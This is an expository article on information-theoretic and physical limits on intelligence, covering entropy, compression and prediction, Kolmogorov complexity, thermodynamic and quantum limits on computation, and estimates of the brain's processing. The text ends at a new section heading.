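# Information-theoretic bounds on intelligence and prediction: what limits on entropy, data and computing power say about AI progress

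## Entropy, prediction and computing power: the quantities behind the bounds

Information-theoretic bounds on intelligence are attempts to set an upper limit on what a mind or a machine can do by measuring the bits in its training data, the operations its hardware can perform, or the unpredictability of whatever it has to predict. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, founded information theory in 1948 with a measure of uncertainty. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently tied information to the length of computer programs. More recently, the builders of large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, have measured the arithmetic operations that go into a model and the prediction error that results. Arguments about how far AI can go use all of these quantities, which are easy to confuse with one another.

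### Entropy and the price of a wrong model

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how much uncertainty there is in a choice among outcomes whose probabilities are known. He wanted a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and stays consistent when one choice breaks down into two successive ones. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula qualifies:

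H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of a source is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits per toss, and a coin with two heads has none.

Shannon gives the example of a source that produces four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each letter independent of the one before. A code that gives every letter two binary digits uses 2 bits per letter. A better code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each letter ends without separators. The average length is 1.75 bits per letter, which equals the entropy of the source, so no code can have a shorter average length. Shannon's source coding theorem generalizes this result. Long messages can be encoded at an average length per letter as close to the entropy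 as one likes, but no code can go below the entropy and still let the receiver recover the messages exactly.

That code depends on knowing the probabilities. Suppose two designers have them wrong. One assumes that all four letters are equally likely, while the other has the order backwards and expects D half the time, C a quarter of the time, and A and B an eighth each. The ideal code length for a letter is minus the logarithm of the probability that the designer's model assigns to it, which gives the following lengths.

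| Letter | True probability | Bits with the true model | Bits with the uniform model | Bits with the backwards model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 2 | 2.625 |

The average in the last row is the cross-entropy between the source p and the model q, and it splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

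The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It measures the extra bits needed because the model is wrong, which come to 0.25 per letter for the uniform model and 0.875 for the backwards one. The backwards model therefore does worse than treating every letter as equally likely. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. A better model can reduce the divergence to zero but cannot reduce the entropy, which people who study language models therefore call the entropy floor, or irreducible loss.

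The floor depends on the information the predictor has. Shannon proved that extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the entropy of the next letter given the previous ten is at most its entropy given the previous two. He also proved that this entropy falls toward the entropy of the source as the number of preceding letters grows. For English he could extend the calculation only to about eight letters, which he thought was enough to show that half of written English is redundant. Any figure for the entropy of a language therefore depends on a context length, even if the length isn't stated.

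### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Codes that work letter by letter are wasteful when one letter is very likely. A letter with probability 0.9 ideally takes 0.15 bits, but the shortest code available is one whole digit. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by turning the entire message into a single number. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurred, then divides that slice in the same way for the next symbol, and repeats this until the message ends. With Shannon's four letters, the B in the message BA selects the slice from 0.5 to 0.75, and the A narrows it to 0.5 to 0.625. The encoder sends the shortest binary fraction that identifies the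 last slice, here 100. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the letters.

The width of the final slice is the probability that the model gave to the whole message, and identifying a slice of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits. Each symbol therefore adds minus the logarithm of its predicted probability to the code length. Developers train language models to minimise the average of this quantity over text, which is called cross-entropy loss. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that the expected code length is at most the entropy, plus the divergence, plus 2 bits for the whole message, however long it is.

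Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that was trained mainly on text. Combined with arithmetic coding, it compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format made for images, reached 58.5% on the photographs, and FLAC, made for audio, reached 30.3% on the speech. These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. When Delétang and colleagues included it for Llama 2, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the total for a gigabyte of Wikipedia was about fourteen times the size of the original. Including the model matters when compression is used to measure intelligence, because a large enough model could simply contain the file.

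Mazor and colleagues proved that, conversely, a good compressor yields a good predictor if it preserves order, meaning that inputs earlier in dictionary order get earlier codes. Arithmetic coding has this property. Without it, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert). An efficient compressor can then reduce some sources to exactly their entropy, while every efficient next-symbol predictor suffers an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the text. For example, suppose a file begins with a long string of scrambled digits and ends with the short key from which a program produced them. A compressor with access to the whole file can keep only the key. A predictor with limited computing power, working from left to right, meets the digits first and can do no better than guess.

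### Nats, tokens and perplexity

Papers report the same loss in several units. Machine-learning researchers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats instead of bits; one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. They also report loss per token (a word or fragment of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary), while older work reports it per character. Many also report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, or 2 raised to the loss in bits. Perplexity can be thought of as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty.

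Converting a per-token figure to a per-character one requires the average token length, which depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained on 96 gigabytes of web text that came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. At that token length, a loss of 2 nats per token, which is 2.89 bits, is roughly 0.69 bits per character. The corresponding perplexity is 7.4 per token but only 1.6 per character. Two models with different tokenizers can therefore have very different perplexities per token and predict the text equally well, so only the figure per character or per byte allows a fair comparison.

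### Two ideals with no limit on computation

Entropy is defined for a source with probabilities, and some objects have no obvious source. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, asked how much information *War and Peace* contains, and whether it is reasonable to place the novel in a set of possible novels and give each a probability. He proposed to drop the probabilities and measure an object's information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a random thousand-digit number with a thousand 9s in a row. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while the random number has no description much shorter than itself. Formally, K(x) is the minimum of length(p) over all programs p for which U(p) = x, where U is a universal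 computer, one that can run any program. Choosing a different U changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, which hardly matters for long strings but can matter a good deal for short ones. No procedure computes K in general, because there is no general way to tell whether a candidate program will ever finish. Kolmogorov also noted "one important disadvantage" of the idea, that it ignores how hard the program is to run, so an object with a short program may still take impractically long to produce.

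Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, had already based a method of prediction on the same idea. His ideal predictor, in its usual modern form, is a weighted average of every predictor that anyone could write as a program, where a program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ. As data come in, the programs that predicted well gain weight. Over a sequence of any length, the average loses at most n bits more than any given program of n bits. If a program of a million bits could predict the weather perfectly, Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most a million bits in total while learning to match it.

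No machine can run it, though, and more hardware would not help. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. A second program could run it, find a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less, write that bit down, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor loses at least one bit on every digit of it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and he doubts that approximations help, because any computable approximation gives up universality. This limit applies to every possible algorithm but is mild in practice, because it does not rule out a program that succeeds on the sequences people care about.

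Shannon's entropy ignores computing time as well. Shannon noted that a machine that calculates the digits of π has zero entropy, because its output is fully determined. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the further example of pseudorandom number generators, which turn a short key into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from noise. By Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, the string contains hardly more information than the key. But for any real observer without the key, it is nearly all noise. Their measure, epiplexity, counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

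### What processing can do to a signal

Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. One might expect 990 bits a second to get through. The receiver, however, does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second, so the true rate is 919. The general form of this subtraction is the mutual information between a signal X and what arrives, Y:

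I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Now let someone process Y into Z by any means whatever, with no further access to X. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

No software at the receiving end can increase the 919 bits to 920. The two sides of the inequality are equal when Z keeps all the information Y contains about X. The inequality applies to Shannon information about one specified source. Like the rest of Shannon's theory, it does not account for how much work it takes to extract that information.

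### Operations, stored bits and learned bits

Computing power enters the arguments through another unit, the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is a total, in FLOP; the speed of hardware is a rate, in FLOP per second. Kaplan and colleagues derived the usual rule of thumb for language models. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so

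training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need 20 hours. The rule leaves out some work, such as the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, and Kaplan and colleagues justify this for the model shapes they studied. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three ways of counting FLOP on one set of training runs, and the fitted exponent that links compute to loss ranges from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the method. Extrapolated over a millionfold increase in compute, the lower exponent would divide the reducible part of the loss by about 2.5 and the higher by about 2.8.

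Operations are not bits, and a bit on a disk is not a bit learned. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the last of these directly. They trained small models on random strings, in which there is no pattern to find, and calculated how much shorter a code for the strings became with the trained model in hand. As they added data, the total rose and then stopped, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra storage held nothing. Applied to the model with 8 billion parameters, their figure gives a capacity of some 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, in a file of about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bits, after 7.2 × 10²³ operations. (The extrapolation is a long one, as the largest model in their table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters.)

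Estimates other than 3.6 bits per parameter come from different set-ups. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares that figure with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2, which came from made-up facts instead of random strings, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrives at about 0.8 in another set-up. All of these figures measure rote memory. A model that has learned to add can answer sums that were not in its training data, and its capacity in memorised bits is a poor guide to how many of them it can answer.

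### From a resource to a ceiling

Every argument of this kind combines a limit on some resource, an estimate of how much capability each unit yields, and a conclusion about the most capability anyone can get. Lu and colleagues make a modest argument of this kind, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also summarises. The resource is parameters, and the yield is the number of facts a model retains per parameter, which they found stayed steady as models grew. They concluded that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

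The argument usually depends most on its middle part, the yield. Lu and colleagues' yield depends on the number of passes and on the training method, and their conclusion covers only facts held inside the network, so it doesn't apply to a much smaller model that can look things up in Wikidata. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, data and compute, are yields of the same sort. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, a figure specific to the networks and training methods of 2020. An argument applies to every possible method only if its yield does. The source coding theorem and Putnam's proof do apply to every method, but they are about code lengths and sequences of bits, and converting those into the ability to prove a theorem or run a company nearly always takes an estimate.

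People who weigh these arguments fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that physical law permits so much more computation than today's machines perform that its limits don't matter for planning. The second uses the human brain's signals and energy use to infer how much computation intelligence requires, or how little room there is to surpass the brain. The third argues that a learner cannot end up with more information about the world than its data contain. The fourth replies that each argument relies on how much capability present methods get from a given amount of computing or data, and that better methods keep getting more.

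## The view that physical law leaves wide room above today's computers

People who hold this view accept that physics limits computers, but use calculations to argue that the limits are remote. The best-known calculation is from *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), in which Seth Lloyd, a mechanical engineer at MIT, works out the most that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could compute. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Anders Sandberg applied similar limits to computers as large as planets, and thought it quite probable that people could build machines far beyond any evolved being in speed, density and size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has relied on the same kind of calculation.

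### The heat of an erased bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. The laws of motion for a closed system are one-to-one, so two different starting states never become the same state. Yet erasing a bit leaves the memory at 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which then have twice as many possible states. Doubling the number of states adds k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Multiplying by the temperature T gives the heat:

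E ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that. Antoine Bérut and colleagues first measured the heat in 2012, and in 2016 another group flipped nanomagnetic memory bits using 44% more energy than the minimum. The minimum applies to erasure done arbitrarily slowly. Faster erasure takes extra energy, in inverse proportion to the time it takes.

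AI chips use far more energy per operation than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year. It draws 700 watts and performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 250 million times kT ln 2. But a multiplication erases far more than one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a 4-bit operation has to switch at least 30 transistors, and perhaps as many as 3,000. Multiplier circuits grow roughly with the square of the precision, so the range for 16 bits is 480 to 48,000. The comparison below counts each switch as one erased bit.

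| Bits erased per 16-bit operation | Least heat per operation (joules) | H100's energy as a multiple of it | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 250 million | 8.4 |
| 480 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 510,000 | 5.7 |
| 48,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5,100 | 3.7 |

The middle row is probably the fairest measure of the room left for conventional logic, since the 48,000 includes overhead that a more efficient design could remove. Using a newer chip than the H100 would narrow the gap only slightly. Processors of this type have doubled in efficiency about every 2.7 years, so the H100's 2026 successors should be two or three times as efficient, a gain of less than half an order of magnitude.

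*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a far larger gap, estimating that a language model uses about 1.8 joules per token, or some 5 × 10¹⁹ times the Landauer minimum. That minimum counts only 12 erased bits per token, roughly the information in the token itself, so it applies only to a machine that could do the trillion or so operations behind each token without erasing anything along the way. Counting 480 erasures for each operation shrinks the gap to a factor of about a million.

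### Computing without erasing

Such a machine is possible in principle, because Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, while a NOT gate loses none. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be done using only steps that lose no information.

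Lloyd explains how using the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs, X, Y and Z. It passes X and Y through unchanged, and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, the third output is X AND Y. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs. Gates of this kind can carry out any logical computation. Intermediate results accumulate, and a reversible computer clears them by copying out the answer and then running the whole computation backwards. Sandberg cites a result that the running time grows only by a constant factor, and the memory by a factor of Tᵃ, where T here is the original running time and a can be as small as one likes.

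A reversible computer still needs energy to run. It draws the energy for each operation from a store such as a battery and returns it afterwards, so Landauer's limit does not apply to these operations, but the limits on speed described below do. The computer also cannot avoid all erasure. Correcting an error turns several faulty states into one correct state, which loses information. Sandberg shows that error correction can require little erasure, because the chance that heat knocks a bit out of place falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier that holds the bit. For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, typical of a molecular bond, the factor at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Erasure is harder to avoid when the computer takes in observations from outside. It cannot run the rest of the world backwards, so if it keeps taking in new data with a fixed memory, it eventually has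 to overwrite the old.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit recovers the charge on each wire, which ordinary chips dump. Lloyd reported considerable savings in experimental reversible circuits, but Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their forecast because chipmakers would have to redesign their devices substantially.

### How fast matter can change

For a computer to do anything, it has to move from one state to another that a measurement could tell apart from the first. Quantum mechanics calls such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that the move takes at least

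t ≥ h/4E = πħ/2E

where E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have, h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and ħ is h/2π. The proof takes a few lines. A quantum state is a mixture of components with definite energies Eₙ and weights |cₙ|², and each component turns like a clock hand at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

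S(t) = Σ |cₙ|² e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

and the two states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0, that is, when the hands have moved far enough out of step to cancel. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

At the moment of orthogonality the real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 4Et/h ≥ 1.

The maximum rate is therefore 2E/πħ, or about 6 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule. Lloyd sets E to the entire mass-energy of a kilogram, mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Spreading the energy over more gates doesn't change this total, because each gate runs proportionally slower. Margolus and Levitin give half the rate for a long computation, since the higher figure applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. In the 1960s, the mathematician Hans Bremermann had calculated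 a limit of c²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Critics objected to how Bremermann interpreted the uncertainty principle, but his result is within a factor of four of Lloyd's.

These figures assume that a limit on how fast a system changes state also limits how fast it computes, which is open to question. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system that carries out a circuit of any number of gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states. The computation travels as a broad wave across many settings of an internal clock, so the gates run in a definite order but the time of any single gate is very uncertain. The ratio of speed to energy then grows in proportion to the number of gates, without limit. Margolus and Levitin's theorem still holds, because it concerns orthogonal states. Jordan argues that a limit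 on computing speed needs further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals. If anything, this supports the view that physical law leaves wide room above today's computers, since a ceiling calculated from energy alone would be too low.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that quantum computers reach the limit if E counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their gates, while biological information processing mostly runs much slower than the limit allows. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a finite system cannot reach the limit exactly if all of its possible states have some probability, as they do at any temperature above absolute zero.

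### How much matter can store

Jacob Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, defends a limit on storage that he had proposed in 1981. An object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy, in nats, of at most

S ≤ 2πER/ħc

The idea came from a thought experiment about black holes. Someone lowers an object into a black hole, and the object's entropy disappears from view. The hole's surface area increases, and its entropy increases with it, by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object had held more entropy than this, total entropy would have fallen, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

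Sandberg converts the limit to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius. A one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre (a radius of 6.2 centimetres) could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Physicists have disputed the limit, largely over the meaning of E and R. As *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) recounts, quantum fields in a confined region can have negative energy, for which the formula would give a negative limit on information. Bekenstein replies that such puzzles leave out part of the system. One critic imagined a sphere divided by conducting walls into n shells, containing a single photon that could be in any of 3n states. The entropy, ln 3n, rises with every added shell while the photon's energy stays about the same. But the walls need charged particles to conduct, and Bekenstein calculates that the mass of those particles raises the limit well above ln 3n. He claims the limit holds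 only for complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak.

Lloyd uses a much tighter estimate, the maximum entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy can have in a litre. Reaching it means turning all of the matter into radiation, which would hold 2.13 × 10³¹ bits at 590 million kelvin. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Lloyd compares such a computer to a thermonuclear explosion and does not expect anyone to build it. Even with one error in ten billion operations, carrying the errors away as heat would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the sun.

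His more conservative calculation leaves the matter in its ordinary form. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and ordinary electromagnetic forces carried out the logic, the machine could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total. An H100, at 480 switches per operation, makes about 5 × 10¹⁷ switches per second, about 22 orders of magnitude fewer.

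Most of that difference depends on reversible computing. If every one of the 10⁴⁰ operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine with the H100's 700 watts can erase at most 2.4 × 10²³ bits a second, whatever it weighs. Conventional logic at that power could therefore gain between five and six of the 22 orders of magnitude, and the rest would need reversible computing, which nobody yet has at scale. Five or six orders is still a great deal of room, so the view doesn't depend on Lloyd's larger numbers.

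### Limits that engineers would meet sooner

The chips in use today would run out of room before that. Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, can ever reach. They start from the energy of a transistor switch. Holding a bit reliably against thermal noise takes ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum, and they allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. To this they add the wires. Charging them costs

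E = C × L × N × V²

per operation, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. The capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre for at least 15 years, and they doubt that practical chips can go below 0.1 volts. Wires already account for much of the energy. Fetching a single bit from a chip's external memory takes around 5 picojoules, some thirty times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation.

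Drawing values at random from the plausible range of each quantity gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. For 16-bit operations, this is equivalent to about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, but each operation would still use about 2,500 times the heat floor in the middle row of the table. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the improvement would take about two decades.

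This leaves training with an electricity cost that cheaper hardware can't remove. The earlier example training run of 7.2 × 10²³ operations would use about 142,000 kilowatt-hours on H100s at full speed, or roughly $14,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the estimated CMOS limit, the same run would use about $70 of electricity. Once hardware reached that limit, ten times the operations would always take ten times the electricity. The estimate covers only one family of methods and excludes analogue and optical computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic.

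Signal delay, by contrast, applies to every design, because nothing travels faster than light. In one tick of the H100's clock, light covers 16 centimetres. Sandberg measures the delay by the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the machine. That number is about one for the brain, assuming signals at about 100 metres a second, cycles of a millisecond and a length of 10 centimetres. For the chips of 1999 it was a hundredth or less. The delay grows with the size of the machine. By the formulas in Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a signal would take nearly half a second to cross a computer the size of Jupiter, and about a quarter of a second to travel between two random points in it. Such a machine could still do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but it would have to leave most decisions to its parts or think slowly as a whole.

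Heat causes trouble in large machines too, since volume grows with the cube of the radius and surface only with the square. For a sphere that cools by radiation alone, Sandberg derives a maximum radius of

r = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, and P is the heat produced per cubic metre. At 1,000 kelvin and one watt per cubic metre, the radius could be 170 kilometres. Sandberg also considers a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, each erased 10¹⁵ times a second. It would produce 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre, and by the same formula it could be no more than about 60 nanometres in radius. Pumped coolant and large radiators would relax this, and so would a flatter shape. Density, speed and size trade off against one another, then, and a designer cannot take the best figure for each and multiply them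 together.

### What a count of operations leaves out

This view leaves largely open what all these operations would accomplish. Sandberg treats "software limits" as important but outside his subject. These include the difficulty of problems, of writing correct programs and of acquiring information. Lloyd describes a collision between two heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator as a computation of about 10⁴ operations on 10⁴ bits. The collision runs at the physical limit, but no one expects to be able to use it for ordinary tasks such as word processing.

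Breaking codes by trial and error is one of the few tasks where a limit on operations directly limits the results, because trying each key takes at least one operation. At Bremermann's rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could try all 256-bit keys in about two minutes, but trying all 512-bit keys would take about 10⁷² years. Other methods need fewer operations. Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm would find a 512-bit key in about 2²⁵⁶ steps, the square root of the number of keys, though the steps have to run largely one after another. A flaw in the cipher could reduce the number of steps much further. Nobody knows how many operations the best possible method would need for designing a drug or doing good research.

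## The view that the brain's information processing sets the scale for machine intelligence

We can't derive from physics how many operations good research takes, but people do research, so whatever happens in a human brain must be enough. This is the main reason to use the brain as a measure. The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and anatomists can count its parts. It weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. They connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where a spike in one neuron affects the next. Estimates of the brain's information processing range from 10 bits per second to 10²¹ operations per second, mostly because they measure different things.

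### Operations per second

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job researchers understand fairly well. It detects edges and motion in about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second, and sends the results down the optic nerve. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

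10⁶ patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much work as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) checked the assumption against chess. By the same measure, the computers that reached world-champion level had about 1/30 of human processing power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. This check is loose because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. The paper predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

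Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and compares four ways of making the estimate. One is Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain whose function machines can already imitate. Carlsmith gave it less weight than a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. Each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receives a spike between 0.1 and 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer can imitate the effect of each signal with a single operation, the low end is 10¹³ FLOP per second. Allowing up to about a hundred operations per signal, to cover more complicated processes in synapses and neurons, raises the high end to about 10¹⁷.

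A third method derives an upper limit from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. At body temperature, that is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith thought matching the brain was unlikely to require more than this limit, though he did not consider the method conclusive. The fourth method, which he discussed only briefly, infers computing capacity from the communication between neurons.

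Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Both estimates assume ample memory and the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. One researcher who simulated a brain lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synapses, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

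These numbers are uncertain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith noticed that experts differed over the burden of proof. Some started with simple models and wanted evidence that more detail was needed, while others started with the full biological detail and wanted evidence that they could leave any of it out. He also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned toward low estimates.

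### Ten bits per second

Measuring human behaviour gives a much smaller number. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English has an entropy of about 1 bit per character, so the typist's output carries about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled deck, worth 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second. The other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects in brief glimpses.

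These rates count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key a little harder does not (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

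The senses take in far more than the 10 bits per second of human behaviour. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, at about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye have a capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve's million fibres, at up to 50 spikes per second and about 2 bits per spike, could transmit only 100 million bits per second. Sensory input of about 10⁹ bits per second is 10⁸ times the rate of behaviour, a ratio that Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, about the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

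The rate of 10 bits per second measures how many alternatives a person chooses among, not how much thinking goes into the choice. A chess player with 32 legal moves communicates at most 5 bits by making one of them, whether finding it took a second or half an hour. Similarly, the language model with 8 billion parameters from the earlier example performs 16 billion operations to produce a token that carries perhaps 3 bits, or about 5 billion operations per bit. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations and produces 10 bits every second uses 10¹⁴ operations per bit.

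The human rate does not limit machines either. At 3 bits per token, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 300 bits per second. Zheng and Meister expect machines to outpace people at every task people now perform. They advise humans to stay off roads built for cars that process kilobits per second.

### What people remember and what synapses could hold

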